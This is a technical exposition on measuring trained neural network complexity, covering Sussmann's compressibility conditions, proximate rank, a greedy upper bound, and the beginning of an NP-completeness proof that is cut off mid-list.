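# Measuring the Complexity of Trained Neural Networks: What Is Computationally Hard and What Can Be Estimated

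## What it means to measure a trained network's complexity

A neural network computes its output from an input by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Those between the input and the output are called hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its incoming weights, adds the products and a bias together, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and sends the result on through its outgoing weights. The full list of a network's weights and biases is called its parameter, which is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Training moves this point step by step to lower the loss, a measure of the network's errors on the training data.

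Measuring a trained network's complexity means assigning a number to how intricate the network is after training, as distinct from the size its designers chose. Researchers want this number mainly because they hope it will explain why some trained networks do well on new data while others of the same size do not. It could also help engineers judge how much they can shrink a network without harming its performance.

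### Why the number of weights is a poor measure

Two networks with the same number of weights and biases can perform very differently on new data, so that number is an incomplete measure of a trained network's complexity. The best-known experiment showing this is by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, once with the true labels and once with a random label for every image. The classifier had 1,649,402 weights and biases, about 33 for each training image, and it reached 100% accuracy on the training set in both runs. On new images, the network trained on true labels was right 85.75% of the time and the one trained on random labels 9.78%, about what guessing would give.

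The network's size and the training procedure were the same in the two runs. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the error on new images rose steadily with that fraction, while the error on the training images stayed at zero. A useful measure of complexity should also change with that fraction, but the number of weights cannot, because it depends only on the network's size.

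Depth has little to do with the effect. A network with a single layer of 512 hidden units fitted 99.34% of the random labels. The same paper describes a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights that can reproduce any labelling of n data points with d coordinates each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, this takes 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the classifier had.

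The classical measures of statistical learning theory fail here for a related reason. Rademacher complexity, for instance, measures how well, on average, the best function in a class can match random labels of plus or minus one on a given set of inputs. If an architecture can fit random labels perfectly, its Rademacher complexity is close to 1, the highest possible value, and the resulting guarantee about new data is empty. More importantly, Rademacher complexity is a property of the whole class of functions that an architecture can compute. Any measure of this kind must give the same value to the network that learned from true labels and the one that memorised noise, because they share an architecture. The puzzle predates these experiments, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) traces it to work by Leo Breiman in 1995 and Peter Bartlett in 1998.

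Evidence that a network trained on true labels learned something simple comes from compression, since the random-label experiment does not establish this by itself. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Detecting Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters*, cites two findings. First, engineers can often train a small network to imitate a large one closely. Second, in pruning experiments in 2021, Stephen Casper and colleagues found many hidden units whose outputs were weak or nearly duplicated those of other units, and they could remove these units without much loss of performance. In both cases the smaller network computes a similar function but seldom the same one, and the match may get worse on unusual inputs. "Simpler than it looks" must therefore be defined more exactly before anyone can measure it.

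### Function, parameter and neighbourhood

Part of the difficulty is that "the complexity of a trained network" can refer to at least three different objects. A very small network is enough to tell them apart. Take two hidden units that both apply the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A hidden unit with incoming weight b, bias c and outgoing weight a contributes a·tanh(bx + c) to the output, and the output is the sum of the two contributions. Let all biases be zero, and compare two parameters:

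- Parameter A has incoming weights 1 and 1, and outgoing weights 2 and 3. The output is 2·tanh(x) + 3·tanh(x).
- Parameter B has incoming weights 1 and 7, and outgoing weights 5 and 0. The output is 5·tanh(x) + 0·tanh(7x).

Both networks compute 5·tanh(x) on every input, so they are functionally equivalent. A measure of the *function* must therefore give them the same value. One such measure is the smallest number of hidden units needed to compute the function exactly, which is one in this case.

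A measure of the *parameter* can distinguish A from B, but different measures may rank them in opposite orders. The sum of the squares of all entries, which engineers often penalise during training, is 15 for A and 75 for B, so A is simpler by this measure. If we count non-zero entries instead, B is simpler because it has three and A has four.

The third object is the parameter's *neighbourhood*, the set of parameters close to it, together with the loss at each of them. Near A, the parameters can change in one way without changing the function, by shifting outgoing weight from one hidden unit to the other while keeping the total at 5. Near B, they can change in two ways, because the second hidden unit contributes nothing and its incoming weight and bias are free to vary. The loss depends only on the function, so it stays constant under these changes. The learning coefficient, a quantity from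 statistics, is one measure based on the neighbourhood. It describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss goes to zero. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the local version of this coefficient to connect practical compression schemes with the theory of short descriptions. Measures of this kind depend on the data as well as the network, because the loss depends on the data.

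Neighbourhoods also matter in practice because a tiny change in the weights can change the exact measure. If one incoming weight of A changes from 1 to 1.001, the network computes 2·tanh(x) + 3·tanh(1.001x), which no network with a single hidden unit of this type can reproduce exactly, so the measure rises from one to two. Trained weights are hardly ever exactly equal or exactly zero, so a count that depends on exact equality will nearly always equal the full size of the network. Farrugia-Roberts addresses this without using a loss function, by defining the proximate rank as the smallest number of hidden units needed to compute the function of some parameter vector within a fixed distance of the given one.

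### Decision problems, certificates and NP-completeness

A definition does not come with a way to compute what it defines. Computational complexity theory studies how much work the computation takes, and it mostly does so through decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer for each input. Its standard example is Boolean satisfiability. The input is a logical formula over variables that can be true or false, such as

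(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z),

and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Here the answer is yes: set x and z to true and y to false. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 assignments, about 10^30, and trying them one by one is hopeless.

The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The class NP contains the decision problems whose "yes" answers have certificates, which are short pieces of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is a certificate. Finding one may take very long, but checking it only requires substituting the values and confirming that the formula is true.

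The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates. "Is this formula false under every assignment?" is in coNP, since a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". No comparable certificate is known for "yes" answers in general. Most researchers believe that P, NP and coNP are all different, though nobody has proved it.

A reduction compares the difficulty of two problems by translating every instance of one into an instance of the other, in polynomial time and without changing the answer. If satisfiability reduces to a problem Y, then a fast algorithm for Y would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability, because one could translate the formula and run the algorithm for Y on the result. Y is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability. A problem is NP-complete if it lies in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin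 in 1973 showed that satisfiability is NP-complete. This makes later proofs much shorter, because one can show that a new problem is NP-complete by describing its certificates and giving a reduction from satisfiability or any other problem known to be NP-complete.

A complexity measure returns a number, and adding a threshold r turns the task of computing it into a decision problem: "Is the complexity of this network at most r?" Repeating the question with different thresholds can recover the number. If the measure counts hidden units and the network has 1,000 of them, ten questions are enough to find the exact value, because each answer can halve the remaining range. If this decision problem is NP-complete, computing the number is at least as hard.

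### Worst cases and bounds

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm gives the right answer on every instance, but the instances that arise in practice may still be easy. Farrugia-Roberts describes the hard instances in the proof as pathological. They sit between several regions of simpler networks, and choosing which way to move amounts to solving a satisfiability problem. Gradient training may never produce networks like them. Farrugia-Roberts compares this to k-means clustering, which is also hard in general but whose hard inputs may be rare among those that people care about.

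That is only a reason for hope. A claim about the typical case must specify what is typical, and nobody has a good specification for trained networks. Parameters drawn at random can't stand in for trained ones, because almost all random parameters are incompressible in the exact sense and training does not draw parameters at random. Whether training selects parameters whose complexity is easy to measure is an empirical question.

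When a network's exact complexity can't be computed, a bound may be enough. To prove that the complexity is at most 40 hidden units, we only need a network with 40 hidden units that does the same job, if we can check that it does. To prove that it is at least 40, we have to rule out every network with 39 or fewer. This is the asymmetry between NP and coNP again, since the smaller network is a natural certificate for the upper bound and there is usually no similar certificate for the lower bound. Fast procedures for compressing networks therefore tend to produce upper bounds. If such a procedure stops at 90 hidden units, the true value may be 90 or it may be 40. Other procedures return estimates, which should be close to the true value but aren't guaranteed to bound it from above or below.

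For any proposed measure, we can ask what it defines and on which object, how much computation its exact value takes, and whether a procedure that takes little computation returns the exact value, a bound, or an estimate. The number of weights takes almost no computation, since anyone can read it off the architecture, but it fails as a definition of a trained network's complexity because training does not change it.

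### Origin of the question, and the separate problem of training

Farrugia-Roberts's 2023 preprint studies, in the words of its abstract, "the computational complexity of measuring neural network complexity". The first "complexity" is the amount of computation the measurement needs, and the second is the property of the network being measured. For networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, the exact number of hidden units that a function requires is easy to compute, but deciding whether a network's proximate rank is at most a given threshold is NP-complete. The preprint's contributions also appear in Farrugia-Roberts's 2022 master's thesis, *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks*.

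In 2024 Farrugia-Roberts revised the preprint under a new title and gave more weight to its greedy algorithm, which quickly computes an upper bound on the proximate rank by grouping similar hidden units. This change seems sensible, since the algorithm is more useful than the hardness result to someone examining a trained network. The abstract of a workshop paper, Farrugia-Roberts's *Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (2024), keeps the exact notion of compressibility and mentions neither proximate rank nor the hardness result.

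Measuring a network differs from training one because the parameter is part of the input. In training, the input is an architecture and a data set, and the problem is to decide whether any parameter fits the data well enough. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete*, proved that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which most researchers believe is harder than anything in NP. The result holds even for networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs. If the weights must come from a small fixed set of integers, the training problem is in NP, but Ganian, Sommer and Sorge (2026), in *Tractability via Low Dimensionality*, showed that it remains NP-hard even with no hidden layer.

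These theorems are about finding a network's parameters, so they don't directly show how hard it is to measure a network whose parameters are already known. They are still a useful precedent for interpreting worst-case results. As Bertschinger and colleagues point out, gradient descent trains networks with millions of units despite such results, though in general without any guarantee on how good the trained network is or how long training takes.

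## Rank and proximate rank: counting the hidden units a network needs

For one small architecture, a fast algorithm can work out exactly how many hidden units a network's function requires. The architecture has one input x, one hidden layer of h tanh units and one output:

f(x) = d + a₁·tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ·tanh(bₕx + cₕ).

In a network with h hidden units, hidden unit i has incoming weight bᵢ, bias cᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, and the output has bias d, so a parameter is a list of 3h + 1 numbers. The rank of a parameter is the smallest number of hidden units a network of this form needs to compute the same function on every input. The algorithm for computing the rank comes from *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023), the revised version of the preprint, and uses a theorem that Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992.

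### Sussmann's conditions

Sussmann's theorem states that a parameter of this architecture is losslessly compressible exactly when at least one of four conditions holds:

- An outgoing weight is zero. The unit adds nothing to the output, so we can delete it.
- An incoming weight is zero. The unit outputs the constant tanh(cᵢ) whatever the input is, so we can delete it after adding aᵢ·tanh(cᵢ) to the output bias.
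- Two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias. Their outputs are identical, and a single unit with the sum of their outgoing weights can replace them.
- Two units have opposite incoming weights and opposite biases. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), their outputs differ only in sign, and a single unit with the difference of their outgoing weights can replace them.

Each condition clearly lets us remove a unit. The harder half of the theorem is that if none of them holds, no smaller network computes the same function. This follows because a tanh unit with a nonzero incoming weight is never a weighted sum of a constant and finitely many other units, provided that no two units in the whole set, including the first, have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite.

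One way to see this is to let x be a complex number. The function tanh(bx + c) becomes infinite at certain points, and the two closest to the real line are π/(2|b|) directly above and below −c/b. At either of these points for a unit with the largest |b| in a proposed sum, all the other units are finite. Units with smaller |b| become infinite only further from the real line, and different units with the same |b| become infinite further left or right. The other units can't cancel the infinity, so the sum can't be constant.

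Suppose a network with five hidden units meets none of Sussmann's conditions, and some network with four hidden units computes the same function. Their difference is then zero on every input. But at least one of the five units has no counterpart among the four, so it remains in the difference with a nonzero outgoing weight, and we have just seen that nothing can cancel it.

### Compression without loss

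The algorithm of Farrugia-Roberts applies these removals in three stages:

1. Delete every unit whose incoming weight is zero and add its constant contribution to the output bias.
2. Change the sign of all three numbers (a, b, c) in each unit whose incoming weight is negative, which leaves the function as it was. Then merge all units that share an incoming weight and a bias, adding up their outgoing weights.
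3. Delete every merged unit whose total outgoing weight is zero.

Take four hidden units, written as (a, b, c), with the values (2, 1, 1), (3, −1, −1), (1, 0, 2) and (4, 2, 0), and let d = 0. The unit (1, 0, 2) has incoming weight zero, so we delete it and the output bias becomes tanh(2), about 0.964. Changing the signs of (3, −1, −1) gives (−3, 1, 1), which has the same incoming weight and bias as (2, 1, 1). The two merge into (−1, 1, 1). The unit (4, 2, 0) matches nothing and stays as it is. No total is zero, so the result is

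f(x) = −tanh(x + 1) + 4·tanh(2x) + 0.964,

and the rank is 2. If the outgoing weight of 3 had been 2, the merged unit would have had a total of zero, and the rank would have been 1. This is why the deletion of cancelling units has to come last: neither unit looks removable until the algorithm merges them.

The algorithm always returns a network that is as small as possible, because that network meets none of Sussmann's conditions. After the three stages, all incoming and outgoing weights are nonzero, and no two units have incoming weights and biases that are equal or negatives of each other.

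Merging is the only stage that takes more than one pass through the units. Comparing every pair of 1,000 hidden units would take about 500,000 comparisons. Sorting the units by incoming weight and then by bias is much faster because it puts matching units next to each other, and the running time then grows as h log h. If we only want the rank, we can count the groups with a nonzero total and skip building the smaller network.

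### Why exactly compressible parameters may still matter

Each of Sussmann's conditions is an equation or a pair of equations, and a parameter drawn from a continuous distribution satisfies a given equation with probability zero. Losslessly compressible parameters therefore have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in parameter space.

With two hidden units, parameter space has seven dimensions, and the parameters of rank at most 1 form six flat pieces within it. Four of these pieces have six dimensions and are given by a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0. The other two have five dimensions and are given by (b₁, c₁) = (b₂, c₂) and (b₁, c₁) = (−b₂, −c₂). Farrugia-Roberts proves that, for any number of hidden units, the parameters of rank at most r form a finite union of linear subspaces, which are flat pieces through the origin. Each subspace corresponds to one way the algorithm could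 remove h − r units, defined by which units it deletes as constants, how it groups the others and with what signs, and which groups cancel.

Calculating the distance from a parameter to any one of these subspaces is routine, but the number of subspaces makes the problem hard. Ten units can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, even before we choose signs or decide which groups cancel.

Training can end at an exactly compressible parameter, even though such parameters have measure zero. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained a large set of networks with one to five hidden units on a regression problem with two inputs, following the gradient until it vanished. In networks without biases, between 10% and 30% of runs ended at a parameter where at least two hidden units had equal incoming weights. Adding biases eliminated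 almost all of these endpoints, so they seem to be peculiar to very simple networks.

An incompressible parameter has only finitely many functionally equivalent parameters of the same size, which differ from it by the order of the units and by sign changes. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, showed that a path of straight segments connects any two equivalent compressible parameters without changing the function, and that seven segments are enough if the rank is at most half of h. Because the function doesn't change, the loss is constant along the path. These flat directions make networks singular models, which a later section discusses with the learning coefficient.

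For trained networks, compressible parameters are worth studying mainly because the networks near them compute nearly the same function as a smaller network. Compressible parameters take up no volume in parameter space, but the region within 0.01 of one has positive volume.

### Proximate rank

Proximate rank, as defined earlier, is the lowest rank within a fixed distance of a parameter w. With that distance written as a radius ε, it is

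prank_ε(w) = min { rank(u) : |uₖ − wₖ| ≤ ε for every entry k }.

Every entry may change by up to ε at the same time, because distance is measured as the largest change in any entry (the "uniform" distance) rather than as straight-line distance.

The proximate rank depends heavily on the radius. In the worked example above, it is 2 at every radius below 0.5. At 0.5 it drops to 1, because changing the outgoing weights 2 and 3 to 2.5 each makes the merged unit cancel. At radius 1 it drops to 0, because we can change (2, 1, 1) to (1, 1.5, 0.5), (3, −1, −1) to (4, −1.5, −0.5), and (4, 2, 0) to (3, 1.5, 0.5). All three units then merge into one with a total outgoing weight of 1 − 4 + 3 = 0, so only a constant remains.

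Farrugia-Roberts shows that the same pattern holds in general. As ε grows, the proximate rank decreases in steps and never increases. It equals the rank for small enough ε and is 0 once ε reaches the largest absolute value of any entry, because the neighbourhood then contains the all-zero parameter. At each value of ε where it drops, it takes the lower value, since the subspaces of low rank contain their limit points. A proximate rank is therefore meaningful only if the radius is stated, and the theory doesn't determine which radius to use.

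Two networks can also compute exactly the same function and have different proximate ranks. Example C.2 of the preprint shows this, here with ε = 1. The parameters w and w′ both have output bias zero and a unit (2, 2, 0). The other unit is (0, 0, 0) in w and (0, 5, 0) in w′. Its outgoing weight is zero in both, so both networks compute 2·tanh(2x) and have rank 1.

Starting from w, we can move the units to (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), which cancel, so the proximate rank of w is 0. We can't make the units cancel starting from w′, because the active unit's incoming weight stays between 1 and 3 and the extra unit's stays between 4 and 6, so the two never match. We can't eliminate the active unit on its own either, because its incoming and outgoing weights both stay at least 1, so the proximate rank of w′ is 1.

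Proximate rank thus measures a parameter's neighbourhood. Equivalent incompressible parameters have the same proximate rank because they differ only by reordering and sign changes, which preserve distances, so the discrepancy affects only compressible parameters. Compressing every network losslessly before measuring it would remove the discrepancy, but could make a network look less compressible. For example, the compressed form of w has the single unit (2, 2, 0), and its proximate rank at radius 1 is 1. The proximate rank of w itself is lower because its useless unit can be used to cancel the other one.

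### A greedy upper bound

Since the exact value is hard to compute, Farrugia-Roberts's greedy algorithm settles for an upper bound. It follows the three stages of lossless compression with each exact test relaxed:

1. Discard every unit whose incoming weight is at most ε in absolute value.
2. Make the remaining incoming weights positive by sign changes, and go through the units in order. If a unit's incoming weight and bias both lie within ε of those of a unit that started an earlier group, add it to that group. Otherwise it starts a new group.
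3. Add up the outgoing weights in each group, after the sign changes. Discard the group if the total is at most ε times the number of units in it, in absolute value.

The bound is the number of groups left. It is valid because each stage corresponds to a move of at most ε. We can set the small incoming weights to zero, move each unit in a group to the position of the group's first unit, and change the outgoing weights in each removed group by equal amounts so that they sum to zero. This gives a parameter within the radius whose rank equals the number returned. In the worst case every unit starts its own group, and the procedure compares each unit with all earlier ones, so the running time grows as h².

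The bound can depend on the order of the hidden units, even though that order has no effect on what the network computes. Suppose ε = 1 and three units have outgoing weight 5, bias 0 and incoming weights 2, 3 and 4. If the procedure processes them in that order, the unit at 2 starts a group and the unit at 3 joins it, but the unit at 4 is more than ε from 2 and starts another, so the bound is 2. If the unit at 3 comes first, both of the others join its group and the bound is 1, which is the true proximate rank.

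A better order doesn't always help. In the worked example at radius 1, the procedure immediately discards (2, 1, 1) and (3, −1, −1) because their incoming weights have absolute value 1. This leaves only (4, 2, 0), whose outgoing weight is too large for it to be discarded, so the bound is 1. The true value is 0, but to reach it we must keep the discarded units and use them to cancel the remaining one. A procedure that decides what to merge and what to cancel one step at a time, rather than jointly, will miss some reductions like this. A later section covers how close fast procedures can get to the true value.

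### From a nearby parameter to a similar function

Farrugia-Roberts argues that a low proximate rank is sufficient for approximate compressibility, because similar parameters compute similar functions. How similar depends on the radius and on the network. Suppose we move every weight and hidden-unit bias by at most ε and leave the output bias alone, which has no influence on rank. Since tanh never exceeds 1 in absolute value and its slope is never more than 1, the output at x changes by at most

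ε·(h + (1 + |x|)·S),

where S is the sum of the absolute values of the original outgoing weights. For 1,000 hidden units with outgoing weights of size 0.1 and inputs between −1 and 1, this is 1,200 times ε. To guarantee that the output changes by no more than 0.12, we need a radius of 0.0001. The actual change will often be much smaller, because the individual changes partly cancel, but a fixed radius guarantees less and less as networks get wider.

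Large outgoing weights are a more serious problem. Consider two units without biases, one with incoming weight 1.001 and outgoing weight 1,000, the other with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight −1,000. If we change each incoming weight by 0.0005, both become 1.0005 and the units cancel, so the proximate rank at radius 0.0005 is 0. But the original network's output is close to x·(1 − tanh²(x)), which rises to about 0.45, while the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

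Training produces pairs of this kind. Martinelli and colleagues found "channels" in the loss landscape along which the incoming weights of two units approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. In the limit the pair computes

c·σ(w·x) + (v·x)·σ′(w·x),

where σ is the activation function and σ′ its derivative. The second term is a gated linear unit: a linear function of the input, v·x, multiplied by a gate that depends on w·x. No single ordinary unit can compute this sum.

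The experiments used a standard random initialisation and trained networks with biases, of different widths and depths, on several regression tasks. On every task, a substantial share of runs ended in channels, and the share was larger when the target function was rough. The final training losses were about the same as at ordinary minima. The channels also appeared with other smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid, which is a shifted and rescaled tanh. Two units with nearly equal incoming weights can therefore compute something together that a single unit can't, so anyone using proximate rank to argue that a network is simple should also check the outgoing weights.

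Conversely, a network can be approximately compressible without being near any parameter of low rank. Practical compression only requires the smaller network to agree with the larger one on relevant inputs. Suppose all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and a network has a unit with outgoing weight 3, incoming weight 5 and bias 500. On these inputs tanh(5x + 500) is 1 to within any computer's precision, so the unit contributes a constant 3 and an engineer can safely delete it. But unless there is a similar unit to merge it with, it only becomes removable under proximate rank at radius 3, where its outgoing weight can be set to zero.

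Farrugia-Roberts also notes that very different parameters can compute similar functions, so a small network may approximate the original well even if it has no equivalent near the original's parameters. A low proximate rank at a suitably small radius is evidence that a network is compressible, but a high one isn't evidence that it is incompressible.

### Evidence from trained networks

According to Farrugia-Roberts, it is an open question whether trained networks lie close to parameters of low rank. Most relevant experiments measure how similar the units' outputs are, or how well a network works with units merged or deleted, rather than the distance to a compressible parameter.

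The pruning experiments mentioned earlier, from *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019), are the closest to Sussmann's conditions. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers and small fully connected networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard, and counted two kinds of unnecessary unit. Prunable units can be removed without changing the output much. Because finding the largest set of them is NP-hard, the researchers deleted random sets of units and recorded how many they could remove before a fifth of the predicted labels changed. Redundant units are those whose activity is a weighted sum of the activity of other units in the layer. The researchers estimated their number with principal component analysis, which they used to find how many independent patterns account for 95% of the variation in activity.

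In all but two comparisons, doubling a network's width more than doubled the number of unnecessary units of the type being counted. The exceptions were redundant units in one large image classifier, Inception-v3, and prunable units in another, ResNet56, when it was trained on random labels. Explicit regularisation made only a modest difference. The scale of the initial weights mattered more: some settings produced mainly prunable units and others mainly redundant ones.

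This suggests that wide networks don't use all their width, but two details limit what we can conclude from it about complexity. The number of necessary units also increased with width, though more slowly, so the wide networks were not just narrow ones with unnecessary units added. Redundant units also increased in networks trained on random labels. Casper and colleagues conclude that growth in the number of unnecessary units doesn't imply that a network will do well on new data.

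Casper and colleagues also define redundancy more loosely than Sussmann does. For example, a unit counts as redundant if its output on the test images is a weighted sum of the outputs of ten other units, even if its weights aren't close to those of any of the ten. Such a unit doesn't lower the proximate rank at a small radius. Farrugia-Roberts sees a striking resemblance between the removals in these experiments and those in Sussmann's theorem. The operations are similar, but Casper and colleagues measured outputs on a data set, while proximate rank depends on weights.

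Research on "condensation" looks at the weights directly. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025; updated April 2026) describes how the units in a layer tend to gather into groups with similar outputs during training. In one experiment, a network with 1,000 tanh units learned to reproduce a single tanh function. By the end of training, the units' incoming weights and biases pointed in only two, opposite directions, and the grouping was tighter when the initial weights were smaller. In another, 100 units with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), settled into a few directions, and the number of directions grew during training.

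If this were typical, the greedy bound would often be low, but it may not be typical. Condensation depends on small initial weights, and some of the clearest examples use extremely small ones, with a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁸ in a network with a single convolutional layer. Standard initialisation schemes in common software use much larger values. In ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, the last convolutional layer showed clear groups but the first did not.

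Sharing a direction is also a weaker condition than being close. Two tanh units with (b, c) equal to (1, 1) and (2, 2) point in the same direction, but they compute different functions and lie a distance of 1 apart. ReLU units that share a direction can be merged exactly, but Xu and colleagues note that for tanh units the merge is only approximate.

A compression experiment comes closer to testing whether units with nearby weights play similar roles. In *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026) trained ten networks with hidden layers of 1,024 sigmoid units to recognise handwritten digits. They then shrank the networks without further training. One method clustered the units of a layer by their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, and another clustered them by their outputs on sample images.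 Both methods merged each cluster into a single unit.

Merging kept accuracy higher than deleting the units with the smallest weights, especially when only a small fraction of units remained. At that level of compression, clustering by weights worked better than clustering by outputs. This is encouraging for proximate rank, which also groups units by their weights. The best method for choosing the replacement unit, however, averaged the cluster's outputs rather than its weights, then used regression to find the single unit that best reproduced this average. On a harder data set of clothing images, the pattern was the same but the differences were smaller.

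The result doesn't show that these networks have a low proximate rank at a small radius. A clustering algorithm returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the units in them are close together, and a network can keep its classification accuracy even when its function changes a lot. Kuniya and Ohkubo also tested only fully connected sigmoid networks on relatively small data sets. Settling the question would require running the greedy bound on trained networks over a range of radii and measuring how much the function changes at each radius.

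### Wider inputs, other activations and deeper networks

The theory extends easily to several inputs and outputs. Each hidden unit then has a vector of incoming weights and a vector of outgoing weights. Two units merge if their incoming weights and biases are all equal or all negatives of each other, and the merged unit can be removed if its combined outgoing weight to every output is zero. Farrugia-Roberts fixes the sign of each unit by the first nonzero entry of its incoming vector, and the same algorithms then work.

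Closeness is a much stricter requirement when inputs have many dimensions. In a network that reads 28 by 28 pixel images, each unit has 784 incoming weights and a bias. Parameter changes of at most ε can merge two units only if all 785 numbers differ by no more than 2ε, up to a common change of sign. A single weight can prevent the merge even if its pixel is black in every image, so the weight never affects the output. Proximate rank is therefore more likely to miss redundancy that matters in practice.

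Three of Sussmann's conditions apply to any activation function, because a unit with no outgoing weight, a unit with no incoming weight, and a pair of identical units are always unnecessary. Only the condition about opposite units depends on the symmetry of tanh. Two opposite sigmoid units similarly merge into one unit and a constant, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z).

What doesn't carry over in general is the guarantee that the result is minimal. With ReLU units,

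ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = (x + 1) − x = 1

for every x. The function is constant and needs no hidden units, yet none of the four units is constant and no two of them are proportional. An algorithm that only compares pairs of units would keep all four.

Methods for merging ReLU units rely on a different property, that a positive factor can move through the activation: ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) for k > 0. *Neuron Merging* (2020) uses this to fold the contribution of removed units into the next layer's weights without needing any data. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges two units if their outputs are similar enough on a batch of inputs and they are active on nearly the same inputs. The result is an approximation because the method accepts weights that are only approximately proportional. For convolutional networks, *Efficient and Flexible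 Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) shows that merging units that point in the same direction leaves the output unchanged.

In deeper networks, redundancy in one layer can hide redundancy in the next. Suppose two units in the first hidden layer are identical. One unit in the second layer receives their outputs with weights 2 and 3, and another receives them with weights 4 and 1. Because their weights differ, these second-layer units don't look like duplicates. Merging the identical first-layer units gives both second-layer units a weight of 5 on the merged unit, so they can be merged too if their other weights and biases agree. Merging layer by layer from the input towards the output catches such cases.

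Other interactions between layers are harder to detect, and Farrugia-Roberts notes that nobody has catalogued them. In 2020, Thiago Serra and colleagues published an algorithm that compresses multi-layer ReLU networks without loss over a chosen range of inputs, but it doesn't always find the smallest network. So for deep networks, merging units layer by layer without loss gives an upper bound on the number of hidden units a function needs, and there is no counterpart to Sussmann's theorem to determine when the bound is exact.

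## Why bounding the proximate rank is NP-complete

The greedy algorithm can overestimate the proximate rank by using too many groups or by missing units that could cancel one another. Farrugia-Roberts shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always avoid either mistake unless P = NP. Finding the best grouping is as hard as covering points in the plane with as few squares as possible, and finding units that cancel is as hard as picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total.

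Both results concern the same decision problem: given a parameter w, a radius ε and a whole number r, is the proximate rank of w at radius ε at most r? The architecture is the same as before, and (a, b, c) again stands for a unit's outgoing weight, incoming weight and bias. The proof needs a reduction from satisfiability and a certificate for every "yes" answer. The reduction passes through two intermediate problems:

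satisfiability → satisfiability of restricted formulas → covering points with squares → bounding the proximate rank.

### Restricting the formulas

The formulas consist of clauses joined by "and". Each clause consists of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. We can draw such a formula as a graph, with a node for each variable and each clause, and a line from each variable to every clause it occurs in.

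The proof turns this drawing into a pattern of points in the plane, which would be difficult if lines crossed or if dozens of lines met at one node. It therefore starts from formulas that meet three conditions:

- Each variable occurs in two or three clauses, and exactly one of these occurrences is negated.
- Each clause has two or three literals.
- The graph is planar, meaning that we can draw it without any lines crossing.

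The formula

(not x or y) and (x or y or not z) and (not y or z)

meets all three. Its graph has six nodes and seven lines, which form two loops with one line in common. Setting y and z to true satisfies the formula, whatever x is.

Satisfiability stays NP-complete under these restrictions, and most of the proof predates the question about neural networks. Cook's 1971 paper reduced general formulas to ones with at most three literals per clause. In 1982, David Lichtenstein showed that the problem stays NP-complete when the formula's graph is planar, and in 2004, Márcia Cerioli and colleagues showed the same when each variable also occurs at most three times.

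Farrugia-Roberts also simplifies the formula. If a variable never occurs negated, or always does, we can choose its value to make every clause containing it true, then delete those clauses. If a clause has only one literal, that literal must be true, so we can fix its variable's value and simplify the rest of the formula. If a variable occurs negated twice and plain once, we can swap the variable and its negation throughout. None of these steps changes whether the formula is satisfiable, and each takes little time.

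### Covering points with squares

In the next problem in the chain, we are given h points in the plane, a number ε and a number r. We must decide whether r squares of half-width ε, with sides parallel to the axes, can be placed to cover every point.

We can also ask whether the points can be divided into r groups so that no two points in the same group differ by more than 2ε in either coordinate. This question is equivalent because each such group is at most 2ε wide and 2ε high, so one square contains it. The equivalence fails for discs of radius ε, because the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2ε are all within 2ε of one another, but no disc of radius ε contains all three.

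To translate a formula into points, we lay out its graph on a grid so that each node occupies a cell and each line runs horizontally or vertically from cell to cell. Polynomial-time algorithms for this have existed since the 1980s. We then replace each occupied cell with a unit square tile, using variable tiles and clause tiles for the nodes and edge tiles for the lines between them. Forty types of tile are enough, or nine if we don't count rotations and reflections separately.

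We put a point at the middle of the shared side wherever a line crosses from one tile to the next. The other points lie inside the tiles, at least 1/4 from the sides. We use squares of half-width 1/8, so two points can share a square only if they differ by at most 1/4 in each coordinate. So no square can contain interior points of two different tiles. A boundary point can share a square with interior points of either adjacent tile, and the proof depends on which tile that is.

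We allow each tile two or three squares, the smallest number that covers its interior points. The interior points are arranged so that these squares can also reach some of the tile's boundary points, under the following rules:

- The squares of an edge tile can reach either of its two boundary points but not both.
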